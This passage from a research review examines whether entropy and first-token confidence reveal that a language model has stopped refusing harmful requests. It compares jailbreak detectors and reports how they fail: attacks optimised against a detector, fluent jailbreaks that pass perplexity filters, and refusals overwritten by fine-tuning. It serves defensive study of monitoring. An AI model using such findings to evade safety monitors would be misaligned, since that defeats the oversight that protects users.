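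Two other results from Candogan and colleagues support the view that losing a refusal changes the distribution. They instructed Vicuna to begin its answers to ordinary questions with "Sure, here is", an opening that some attacks also try to produce. False positives fell from 11.8 to 0.5 percent, so the agreeable opening did not itself trigger the detector. They also tried to optimise attacks on Llama 2 while keeping the output distribution close to its usual shape on ordinary prompts. Unconstrained attacks usually succeeded within 300 steps, but none of the constrained ones succeeded in 500.

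### First-token confidence

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses a single number, the probability of the most likely first token, called the model's confidence in the paper. High confidence usually means low entropy, but one input can have both higher confidence and higher entropy than another. In an example from the paper, one input gives three tokens logits of 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them 10, 8 and 8. At temperature 1, the second input has higher confidence (0.79 against 0.73) and higher entropy (0.67 nats against 0.58). At temperature 2, the first input has higher confidence (0.62 against 0.58).

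Chen and colleagues put a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt and compute the model's confidence at a temperature chosen on training data. The detector flags the prompt if confidence falls below a threshold. The added instruction raises confidence more on ordinary prompts than on jailbreak prompts, which widens the difference between them. Detection adds almost no computation, because the model's answer to the modified prompt can go straight to the user.

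Across six open models and four sets of jailbreak prompts, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. GradSafe, a baseline that analyses the model's gradients, scored between 0.71 and 0.96, and a filter based on prompt perplexity scored between 0.01 and 0.82.

Without the added instruction, confidence still worked fairly well on the Llama 2 models, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.98. But on one set of jailbreak prompts, its AUROC was 0.17 on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 0.05 on the 13-billion version. An AUROC of 0.05 means that the larger model was nearly always more confident about its first token under attack than on an ordinary prompt, so a detector that flagged low confidence would have flagged mainly harmless questions.

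Adding the instruction raised these two figures to 0.80 and 0.94, so most of the signal on Vicuna came from how the instruction changed the model's confidence. Without the instruction, the model's confidence differed in the opposite direction from the one expected. The view that losing a refusal raises entropy therefore can't hold for every model and every attack.

Chen and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why confidence usually falls. The first, residual resistance, is that a safety-trained model pushed into complying may still assign considerable probability to refusing, which leaves less for the opening it ends up using. The second is that jailbreak prompts are out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training text. Odd characters or obscured meaning could make the next token harder to predict.

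If low confidence comes from residual resistance, it is a sign of a weakened refusal, but if it comes from unfamiliar text, it shows only that the prompt is strange, and the model may still refuse. One way to tell which is to check what other first tokens are likely, which neither confidence nor entropy shows. If the cause is residual resistance, these must include refusing openings such as "I cannot", while a strange prompt could spread the probability over almost anything.

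Chen and colleagues also tested an attack optimised against both Vicuna and the detector, and the AUROC fell to 0.48, about the level of guessing. In contrast, the attempts by Candogan and colleagues on Llama 2 failed, though the two experiments used different models and constrained different properties of the output. The result on Vicuna shows that an attack can succeed without low first-token confidence.

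### SENTRY and the first ten tokens

A test of whether high entropy marks a lost refusal needs harmful requests that the model refuses. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, included them. Their detector, SENTRY, has the model write ten tokens, always choosing the most probable one, and computes a weighted average:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{10} w_t\,(-\ln p_t)$$

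Here $p_t$ is the probability of the chosen token at position *t*. The weight $w_t$ reflects how much removing that token would change the meaning of the sentence, and the weights add up to 1. Rubenbauer and colleagues call $-\ln p_t$ token entropy, but it depends only on $p_t$. SENTRY is therefore closer to an average of Chen and colleagues' confidence over ten positions than to the entropy of the full distribution.

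The experiment covered eight models and used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreak prompts. The scores below are averages over the middle half of each group. The percentages show how many prompts the model answered, judged by a search for refusal phrases.

| Model | Harmless: score | Plain harmful: score | Plain harmful: answered (%) | Jailbreak: score | Jailbreak: answered (%) |
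|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.42 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.44 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 6 | 1.22 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.74 | 94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 62 | 0.59 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 94 | 0.81 | 100 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 86 | 0.16 | 96 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

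SENTRY flags a prompt if the prompt's score exceeds the 75th percentile for harmless prompts, so it flags about a quarter of harmless prompts by design. On Llama-3-8B it caught every successful attack, and 72 percent of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 0.84. An unweighted average scored 0.69, and Llama Guard 3 1B, a Meta model trained to label harmful content, scored 0.63, but Llama Guard had only ten tokens to classify, fewer than it needs. On Llama 2, the unweighted average did as well as SENTRY. On Vicuna, SENTRY scored 0.45 and Llama Guard 0.88.

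A larger test, with 600 prompts, gave F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.82 on the four Llama models and Mistral, 0.59 on Vicuna, and 0.35 on Falcon3. In both tests, a third of the prompts were jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are rare in ordinary use, so a much smaller share of flags would be correct there.

The four Llama models show the pattern the view predicts. They refused nearly all the plain harmful requests, with low scores. Most of the jailbreak prompts succeeded, and scores on jailbreak prompts were about three to eight times those on harmless prompts. But jailbreak prompts contain stranger text than plain requests, so results from these models alone can't show whether the higher scores come from the lost refusal or the strange text.

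Falcon3 refused all 50 jailbreak prompts, and its score stayed at 0.09, below its score on harmless prompts. Strange text was evidently not enough to produce a high score when the model kept refusing. Rubenbauer and colleagues treat Falcon3 as a model on which they couldn't properly test their detector, but its results are some of the best evidence in their data that high entropy marks a lost refusal. Falcon3 is still only one model, and once a model begins writing a stock refusal, that text would keep the score low.

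The results on Vicuna can also support the view. All three detectors did worse on it than on the Llama models, and Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute their weak result to the model's poor safety training. If attacks raise entropy because a trained refusal competes with a harmful answer, entropy should rise less in a model with a weak refusal.

The plain harmful requests that models answered are harder to reconcile with the view. The DeepSeek model appeared to answer 94 percent of them, yet its average score was 0.16, close to the 0.12 for harmless prompts. If a high score marked harmful compliance, these answers should have scored high. Someone who holds the view could reply that this model had no firm refusal to lose. The 94 percent may also be too high, because this is a reasoning model and its first ten tokens probably belong to a chain of thought that could still end in a refusal.

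The DeepSeek model's scores on jailbreak prompts are doubtful for a related reason. The lower and upper quartiles were both 0.81, so at least half of the prompts received almost the same score. The model probably began its answers to these prompts with the same ten tokens whatever the request. If so, the high score reflects the probability of a fixed opening and is little evidence of whether the model went on to comply.

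## The view that entropy shows only uncertainty or variety of wording

Refusals are some of the most repetitive text a chat model writes. Almost any other reply to a harmful request is less predictable, whether the model complies, asks what the user means or refuses in fresh words. People who doubt that entropy is evidence that a model has stopped refusing therefore argue that a rise in entropy shows only that it has moved away from its stock phrases, which it can do without complying.

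### How uniform refusals are

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected answers from two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions from the same dataset. The most common five-word opening began about 1 percent of the answers to harmless instructions and over 20 percent of the answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Answers to harmful instructions also had much higher self-BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences each answer shares with the others.

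These counts compare answers to different prompts, while next-token entropy concerns one prompt at a time. The two are connected. If someone pools the answers to many prompts, the entropy of the openings is

$$H(\text{opening}) = H(\text{opening} \mid \text{prompt}) + I(\text{opening};\, \text{prompt})$$

The first term on the right is the entropy for a single prompt, averaged over prompts. The second, called mutual information, measures how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the opening, and it can't be negative. So if the pooled openings have low entropy, the average entropy for one prompt must be at least as low. But that average can also be low when the pooled entropy is high. Ordinary answers could open in a thousand different ways because the prompts differ, even if the model gives nearly all the probability to one opening for each prompt.

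Kim and Kim measured entropy separately for each prompt and still found the difference. Their Llama-3.1-8B model trained on stock refusals had a mean first-token entropy of 0.04 on harmful prompts and 0.62 on ordinary ones. (They don't state the unit, but it is probably nats.) The ordinary prompts gave the model nothing to refuse, so the higher entropy there was not a sign that it had stopped refusing. Much of the entropy difference between refusals and harmful answers may therefore exist between refusals and answers of any kind.

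This could explain the entropy gap that Shen and colleagues reported, since the safe answers in their comparison were probably mostly refusals. The SENTRY results also fit this explanation, because a model's output looked about as predictable when it complied with a plain harmful request as when it answered an ordinary one.

### What low entropy says about a refusal

Shen and colleagues took low entropy as a sign that models "know" when to refuse. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that it may instead come from learning a fixed wording. They fine-tuned a model on a mix of harmful and harmless instructions, changing only the answers to the harmful ones. These were a fixed refusal in one version, a fixed but irrelevant sentence in another, and a safe response written for each prompt in a third. Within about 100 training steps, the model learned to reproduce both fixed sentences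 almost word for word, even on harmful prompts that it hadn't seen in training.

Entropy would presumably be very low for the irrelevant sentence too. The low value might still reflect something the model has learned about harmful prompts, since it has to recognise them to use the sentence in the right place. But an operator who saw the value would learn only that the model was reciting something.

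A recited refusal may not be firm either. Zhang and colleagues gave models safety training with different kinds of refusal, then fine-tuned them on harmless data and tested them on AdvBench. After the fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers rose from 23.9 to 86.5 percent for a Mistral model trained on hard refusals, and from 10.5 to 70.1 percent for one trained on more natural, request-specific refusals. For Qwen, the share rose from 49.3 to 74.8 percent with hard refusals and from 28.8 to 58.7 percent with the more natural ones.

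Zhang and colleagues conclude that stock refusals are easier to overwrite, but their figures support this only moderately. The models with natural refusals were safer both before and after further training, and kept a larger proportion of their safe answers, but they lost about as many percentage points as the others. Further training also differs from adversarial prompting. Still, if low entropy measured how firm a refusal was, the models with stock refusals should have done better.

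### Similar safety, very different entropy

Kim and Kim's comparison of training data is the strongest evidence that entropy can vary without a model refusing any less. The table gives the mean first-token entropy of both versions of each of their four base models, and how often each version complied with requests from AdvBench and four jailbreak-style test sets.

| Model | Trained on | Entropy, harmful prompts | Entropy, ordinary prompts | Complied, AdvBench (%) | Complied, jailbreak-style tests (%) |
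|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stock opening and reasons | 0.04 | 0.62 | 2 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasons only | 1.11 | 0.76 | 2 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock opening and reasons | 0.02 | 0.53 | 1 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | Reasons only | 0.82 | 0.57 | 4 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Stock opening and reasons | 0.01 | 0.44 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reasons only | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock opening and reasons | 0.02 | 0.55 | 2 | 16 |
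| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasons only | 0.77 | 0.64 | 3 | 15 |

Removing the stock opening raised entropy on harmful prompts by a factor of roughly 30 to 60, while compliance changed by no more than three percentage points. Models trained on stock openings had much lower entropy on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, whereas models trained on reasons alone had higher entropy on harmful prompts.

Indecision can add at most 0.69 nats, so at least 0.42 of the 1.11 nats in the second Llama model must come from the choice of words, and the true amount is probably much larger. Kim and Kim used greedy decoding, so the 2 percent in the table is the share of prompts the model complied with. If its average probability of complying under sampling were also about 0.02, indecision would account for at most 0.10 nats.

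An operator who set a threshold of 0.5 nats on the model with stock openings and then switched to the other model would probably flag most of its refusals. A supporter of the warning could answer that nobody should carry a threshold from one model to another, and that operators should look for a rise within a single model. That is a fair reply, because Kim and Kim found these differences between models and didn't track one model under repeated attack. But a single model can also move from stock refusals to more freely worded ones. Howard and colleagues saw this when they raised the temperature, and a change of prompt might have the same effect.

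Another of Kim and Kim's experiments gives this view less support. They kept the reasons but replaced the stock opening with 15 different ways of declining. Compliance on AdvBench rose from 1 to 10 percent in Mistral, from 1 to 6 percent in Gemma and from 2 to 4 percent in Qwen, and stayed at 2 percent in Llama. They don't report entropy for these versions, though the first words were presumably harder to predict. More varied refusals can evidently be weaker, although the models trained on reasons alone show that they don't have to be.

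### Lack of knowledge and freedom of choice

Uncertainty here can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when no relevant information is missing. In language, it arises mainly because many continuations are acceptable. For example, someone who knows exactly what they want to say can still word it in many ways.

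A trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with no way of telling which before the first toss. The best forecast for that toss is 50 percent heads, the same as for a fair coin, so the entropy is 0.69 nats for both. One toss of the trick coin would make every later toss certain, while more information about the fair coin wouldn't improve the forecast.

The same total can hide any mixture of the two. Let $p_k$ be the forecast if hypothesis *k* is true, and $w_k$ the probability of that hypothesis. The entropy of the combined forecast is then

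$$H\!\left(\sum_k w_k\, p_k\right) = \sum_k w_k\, H(p_k) + I$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the entropy that would remain, on average, if we knew which hypothesis was true. *I* is the epistemic part, the average reduction in entropy from finding out. The fair coin has 0.69 nats of the first and none of the second, and the reverse is true of the trick coin. A language model outputs only the combined distribution. Many sets of hypotheses and weights produce that distribution, so we can't calculate the two parts from it alone.

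When a harmful request is worded obscurely, the model's first-token distribution may be flatter than usual. The wording may make it unclear what the user wants, which is epistemic uncertainty. Or the request may be clear but there are several suitable ways to decline it, which is aleatoric uncertainty. In either case, the model may be no more likely to comply.

Indecision about complying can be of either kind. A model might give "Sure" a probability of 0.3 because the request has a harmless reading that it would answer and a harmful one that it would refuse. It might also give "Sure" that probability when the harmful meaning is plain, because its training never made refusal more reliable than that. A clearer prompt would restore the refusal only in the first case.

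Separating the two parts requires more than one distribution. A researcher could train several models independently and measure how much they disagree, which estimates the epistemic part. The researcher could also add a sentence that clarifies the request and check whether the entropy falls, though the new sentence could affect the refusal in other ways. Both methods require more than a single pass through one model, so they lose some of the convenience that made entropy attractive.

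Even the word "uncertainty" may be misleading for a model with refusal training. Kim and Kim's two Llama models started from the same base model and received the same harmful requests, with essentially the same reasons for refusing them, yet their entropy on harmful prompts differed by more than 1 nat. It's hard to see what information about the requests one model could have had that the other lacked. The simpler explanation is that one had learned a fixed opening.

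### When higher entropy accompanies more declining

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a model that declined more often had higher entropy. Its entropy should have been lower if a flatter distribution marked the loss of a refusal. The study didn't involve harmful requests. It used questions that leave out something essential, such as a geometry problem about random points that doesn't explain how the points are chosen. The right response is to abstain, meaning to point out the problem and give no answer.

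One study compared three versions of a reasoning model: the original, one given plain reinforcement learning on incomplete questions, and one trained to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, which stops as soon as it judges that it isn't. Mean entropy over all the tokens generated for incomplete questions was 0.36 nats in the original, 0.39 after plain reinforcement learning and 0.63 in the version that judges first. Abstention rose in the same order, from 18.6 to 52.7 to 88.5 percent in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 21.1 to 63.6 to 72.4 percent in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

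Gu and colleagues' explanation is that the original model recognises a familiar type of problem, fills in the missing condition and writes a routine solution, which is predictable text. The version that judges first had its highest entropy on words naming the missing conditions. In the geometry problem, about 30 percent of the tokens in its answer had an entropy above 1 nat, compared with 8 percent in the original model's answer.

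The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about abstention. Judging first made answers much shorter. In the DeepSeek model, the average length fell from 2,606 tokens to 349, and cutting out a long routine calculation would raise the mean entropy whether or not the model abstained. The results for plain reinforcement learning also fit poorly with a simple link between entropy and abstention, because abstention rose by 34 and 43 percentage points in the two models while entropy rose by only 0.03 nats.

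Entropy seems to have tracked the kind of text each version wrote more closely than whether it answered or abstained, as the doubters would expect. This also suggests that a refusal written for the particular question can have higher entropy than a confident answer, whereas stock refusals tend to have lower entropy.

The original models could also recognise a problem and still answer. According to another language model that read their reasoning, the DeepSeek model identified missing information in 45.3 percent of cases but abstained in only 18.6 percent, so it answered in more than half of the cases where it had identified the gap. Even a perfect measure of its uncertainty would have been a poor predictor of whether it would decline.

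### Low variety and lost refusals

The opposite failure would be a model that stops refusing while its output stays uniform. The AI-run study of semantic entropy may not be an example, even though its detector missed prompts that had produced nearly identical answers. Its abstract, which *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reprints, suggests a different interpretation of those misses.

*The Consistency Confound* tested a detector based on the idea that a jailbreak prompt would produce a mixture of refusals and compliant answers, and therefore high semantic entropy. On Llama and Qwen models and two sets of harmful prompts, the detector missed 85 to 98 percent of the prompts it should have caught. Uniform, template-like refusals accounted for 73 to 97 percent of these misses. Simpler measures of how much the answers varied did better.

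The model had therefore refused most of the missed prompts. Missing them is an error if the aim is to detect harmful prompts. If the aim is to detect when the model has stopped refusing, their low scores were correct, although consistent compliance would also have scored low. The study is good evidence that refusals are uniform, but it provides little evidence about refusals that fail.

It also needs some caution. AI systems did at least 95 percent of the experimental design, execution and writing, by the project's estimate, and no one noticed that some of the outputs were degenerate until a person stepped in. The detector grouped answers by numerical similarity, whereas Farquhar and colleagues' method checks whether they entail each other. The detector's results also changed sharply with its settings.

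*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) gives clearer cases. It examines a detector called JailGuard on a Qwen model that accepts images as well as text. JailGuard makes several altered copies of an input and flags the input if the model's answers to them differ too much. Some attacks got the model to comply with every copy, and JailGuard let them through because the answers all discussed the requested topic and so differed little. In other cases, a refusal and a harmful answer shared a long opening, and the similarity measure missed the difference that came after it.

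JailGuard also made the reverse mistake, flagging a harmless input as an attack. The input was ambiguous, so the model invented different details each time, and JailGuard treated the disagreement as a sign of an attack. The study gives these mistakes as examples and doesn't show how common they are. They do show that answers can be both consistent and harmful, as the symmetry of the decision entropy implies.

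JailGuard, however, compares whole answers, which can be alike in meaning even when their first tokens vary. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) found that systems that choose among several candidate answers produced more unsafe output when the candidates were less diverse. Its entropy measure is even less like next-token entropy, because it is computed over the tokens in the whole pool of candidates. Ten copies of an answer made up of 100 different tokens would have a pool entropy of 4.6 nats, even if the model had been certain of every token. Neither study can show that next-token entropy falls when a model stops refusing.

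Chen and colleagues found that Vicuna had high first-token confidence under one kind of attack. This result comes closer, but Vicuna's safety training was weak, so it may not have refused much even without the attack.

### Is an impure signal still useful?

Supporters of using entropy can accept most of this view and still defend entropy as a warning sign. For that purpose, an operator only needs a number that is usually higher when the model complies than when it refuses, even if other things also affect it.

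Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers to harmful requests comply, and that entropy exceeds some threshold for 80 percent of the compliant answers and 10 percent of the refusals. The probability that a flagged answer complies is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30$$

which is six times the original rate. An operator who sent only the flagged answers to a judge model would check 13.5 percent of all answers and catch 80 percent of the compliant ones. It wouldn't matter to this operator whether the extra entropy came from indecision or from wording. On this argument the uniformity of refusals is an advantage, because it is what makes departures from them easy to see.

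The calculation holds only if the share of refusals above the threshold stays at 10 percent. If the model began to refuse in more varied language, as Kim and Kim's models do when trained on reasons alone, 80 percent of its refusals might exceed the threshold too. A flagged answer would then be no more likely to comply than any other, and the operator would send four fifths of all answers to the judge. Retraining, a new temperature setting, or a prompt that draws out longer and more specific refusals could cause such a change. The defence works best for a model whose refusals stay formulaic under pressure.

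The uniformity of refusals also can't explain all the evidence that entropy shows a model has stopped refusing. Candogan and colleagues found higher first-token entropy for jailbreak prompts than for ordinary ones, but the model answered both, so the difference can't come from a contrast with stock refusals. Doubters have to attribute it to the strangeness of the jailbreak text.

A detector can use entropy even if it moves in different directions in different models. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that the trend in entropy, measured at a layer about 69 percent of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, separated harmful from harmless prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.941. The trend for harmful prompts was downward in the Llama and Qwen3 models and upward in Gemma. Someone with labelled examples from a particular model can learn which direction indicates a harmful prompt. Without them,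 a rise in entropy could indicate either a harmful or a harmless prompt.

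## Whether the signal tracks the prompt or the refusal

A score can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without predicting which harmful prompts the model will refuse. Suppose a model answers all 100 harmless prompts and 20 of 100 harmful ones. Every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, but the 20 harmful prompts it answers score no differently from the 80 it refuses. The score then detects harmful prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but predicts which of them the model will answer no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

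The choice of comparison group can hide this. If a researcher measures how well the score picks out the 20 successful attacks from the other 180 prompts, the AUROC is

$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 80 \times 0.5}{180} \approx 0.78$$

That looks like a fairly good detector of lost refusals, but all of its success comes from the harmless prompts. Tests of first-token confidence that compare jailbreak prompts with ordinary questions have the same weakness, as do the main studies of entropy over the prompt.

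### Entropy inside the network

In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (June 2026), Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues measured entropy while the model read the prompt, before it wrote anything. They used a technique called the logit lens to measure it at several depths in the network as well as at the output.

A language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get the logits for the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state at an earlier layer:

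$$z_t^{(\ell)} = W_U\, h_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Softmax turns these logits into a next-token distribution, which is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped the layers after $\ell$. The usual formula then gives the entropy of this distribution.

The logit lens can be a poor approximation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gave implausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, its output is hard to interpret because a middle layer may represent features differently from the last layer. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge this distortion. They also say that ambiguity, prompt length and tokenization all affect their entropies, and they don't claim to measure epistemic uncertainty.

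### The level of entropy and its trend

Nikolenko and colleagues compared features that describe the level of entropy over a prompt, such as the mean, with features that describe its trend from the first token to the last. A made-up prompt with entropies of 4.0, 3.5, 3.7, 3.0 and 2.4 nats shows the difference:

- The mean is 3.32 nats.
- Monotonicity is the share of steps from one token to the next that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down, three of the four steps count, which gives 0.75.
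- Kendall's τ looks at every pair of positions, and subtracts the share of pairs in which entropy falls from the share in which it rises. One of the ten pairs rises and nine fall, which gives −0.8.

Reversing the order of the five values would leave the mean at 3.32 but give a monotonicity of 0.25 and a Kendall's τ of 0.8.

They tested each feature by itself as a score, without training a classifier. They paired each of three sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and two similar sets, with each of two collections of ordinary, harmless requests, which made six pairings. They used separate data to estimate the typical direction for each model, which was down for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and up for Gemma-7b.

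About 69 percent of the way through the network, monotonicity had a mean AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen3 and 0.759 on Gemma. The other two trend features, Kendall's τ and a similar rank correlation, averaged 0.75 to 0.80 on all three models. Mean entropy at the same depth was less consistent. On one pairing it scored 0.669 on Llama, 0.889 on Qwen3 and 0.617 on Gemma, while monotonicity scored 0.971, 0.939 and 0.741.

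Nikolenko and colleagues conclude from this that the useful signal lies in the trend and is strongest in the middle layers. Their appendix only partly supports this. At the last layer they probed, mean entropy had an average AUROC of 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen3, close to the best trend feature. Monotonicity had already reached 0.931 on Llama at layer 4 of 32.

At Llama's first probed layer, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930. The model has done very little processing by then, so a score this high suggests that the two groups of prompts differ in something simple, such as vocabulary or length. Monotonicity separated two of the pairings perfectly on Qwen3, which also suggests a simple difference. No AUROC in these appendix tables is below 0.5, so the direction of each feature may have been chosen to fit the data, which would inflate the scores of the weaker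 features. The study leaves comparisons with baselines such as length and topic to future work.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The most important control in the study replaces the ordinary requests with hard negatives from JailbreakBench, which are harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Examples include how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and how to approach immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. The table gives the mean AUROC for both kinds of harmless prompt.

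| Model | Monotonicity, ordinary requests | Monotonicity, hard negatives | Kendall's τ, ordinary requests | Kendall's τ, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 | 0.798 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 | 0.752 | 0.417 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 | 0.796 | 0.320 |

With the hard negatives, the AUROC fell below 0.5, the level expected by chance, which means that the harmless prompts usually had the stronger "harmful" trend. When the harmful prompts came from StrongREJECT, one of the three sets, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.090 on Llama and 0.123 on Qwen3. Reversing the direction of the score would fix those two results, but the score would then fail on ordinary requests.

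Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether its meaning is harmful. They describe the result as a diagnosis of what the score measures, since most harmless prompts in real use are routine. That is a reasonable defence of using the score to filter ordinary traffic, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a refusal is failing, because a model is most likely to waver on borderline requests.

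Some of the labels are debatable. One "harmless" prompt asks for an email requesting a user's login credentials, and the appendix describes the wording and intent as close to phishing. Mislabelled prompts could pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but they can't easily explain values near 0.1.

### Models with no trained refusal to lose

The versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b in this study are base models with no refusal training. On Llama, monotonicity still separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.941. This separation can't show that trained refusal has failed, because this model had none. The mean AUROC was the same for Qwen3-8B, which is a chat model.

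The measurement also stops too early to include the start of a refusal. For a prompt of *T* tokens, Nikolenko and colleagues use the entropies at the first *T* − 1 positions, where the model is predicting the next token of the user's text. They leave out position *T*, which gives the distribution over the first token of the answer.

They didn't check whether any prompt got a harmful answer, and they leave tests that label safety-trained models' answers this way to future work. They call the harmful prompts jailbreaks, but AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, which Kim and Kim's fine-tuned models usually refused. A safety-trained model could therefore show a strong "harmful" trend on a request it would almost certainly refuse.

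Entropy and refusal may still be connected in safety-trained models, but the high AUROCs have a simpler explanation, which is that different kinds of text produce different patterns of entropy. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) also computed the entropy of logit-lens predictions at each layer, and found that the pattern across layers could predict the type of prompt and the format of the task. If entropy inside the network can identify kinds of task that have nothing to do with safety, it's less surprising that it can identify harmful requests.

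### Perplexity and surprising text

Many filters for adversarial prompts use perplexity, defined here as *e* raised to the average surprise of the prompt's tokens. A token's surprise is its negative log-probability. A perplexity of 1,000 means the tokens were, on average, as improbable as one drawn from 1,000 equally likely options.

Entropy depends only on the model's prediction, while surprise also depends on the token that comes next. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. The surprise is 0.03 nats if the likely token follows and 4.6 nats if one of the others does. A user's prompt, unlike text the model samples itself, can be consistently surprising where the model's entropy is low.

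Perplexity filters work well against some machine-generated attacks, which add odd strings of characters to a request. Newer machine-generated attacks use more fluent text, so the perplexity of the whole prompt can look normal.

### A detector for sustained changes in entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a detector for these newer attacks. It targets adversarial suffixes, text that a program optimises and adds to the end of a request. Such a suffix often raises the model's entropy over many tokens in a row, even when no single token stands out.

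The detector compares the entropy at each token of the user's message with the entropy over the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions that come first:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - m}{s}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

Here *m* is the median entropy over the system prompt and *s* measures its spread. *W* starts at zero, grows while entropy stays above the median and shrinks when entropy falls below it. The detector raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold. This is called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test.

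Suppose the threshold is 3 and the first five values of *Z* are 0.5, −0.8, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.5. Then *W* is 0.5, 0, 1.2, 2.2 and 3.7, and the alarm goes off at the fifth token. *W* was last zero at the second token, so the detector estimates that the suffix began at the third.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the entropy detector on six open chat models, with 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 harmless prompts for each. They chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks, so perplexity over the whole prompt had an AUROC of about 0.5. The entropy detector had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. Its F1 score was 0.77 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best filter that flagged high perplexity in short stretches of the prompt.

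The position of the alarms shows that the detector responds to the added suffix. On Llama-2-7B, about 80 percent of the prompts that triggered it were attacks, with the alarm coming inside the suffix, and the rest were harmless prompts. It never triggered during the malicious request that came before the suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that normal and malicious requests both have entropies similar to the system prompt's, so a harmful request without a suffix would probably go undetected.

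The same cumulative test worked better on the surprise of each token than on entropy, raising the AUROC on Llama-2-7B from 0.878 to 0.918 and the F1 score from 0.818 to 0.874. The researchers kept entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it. Most of the improvement over the older filters came from adding up evidence along the prompt. On attack families left out when setting the threshold, the entropy detector's F1 scores at the standard setting were 0.45 to 0.49, slightly below the perplexity filters' 0.47 to 0.51.

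In this study, a prompt counted as a positive case if it contained an attack suffix, whether or not the model complied. The suffixes raised entropy at the output of Llama 2, while in the other study, entropy trended downward in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B for harmful requests. The results don't contradict each other, because the models, layers and prompts differ, but they don't support a general rule that rising entropy means danger.

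### Successful attacks in ordinary language

A prompt can also defeat a refusal without looking unusual. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited a perplexity filter with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Testing each prompt on six open models at five filter thresholds produced 3,000 records. Perplexity never crossed the threshold, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks. The attacks' perplexities were at or below the usual range for harmless text, so lowering the threshold would have flagged mostly harmless prompts.

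The 3,000 records are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each of the 100 prompts appears 30 times. Pratap and colleagues also report that a separate check on token ratios filtered 803 records, so the zero applies only to the perplexity signal. The filter's original developers had already warned that it would not work on jailbreaks written by people.

Given the same 100 prompts with the filter in place, IBM's Granite 4.1 complied in 52 percent of its records and Microsoft's Phi-4 in 11 percent, while two other models never complied. A filter that scores prompts with one fixed reference model gives each prompt the same score no matter which model will answer it, so the score can't explain why one model complied and another refused.

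The audit didn't measure entropy. An entropy score taken from the answering model could differ between Granite and the models that refused, and might predict the outcome better than perplexity did. But the audit shows that a refusal can fail without unusual text, which is a problem for any detector that relies on such text.

### What a score over the prompt can establish

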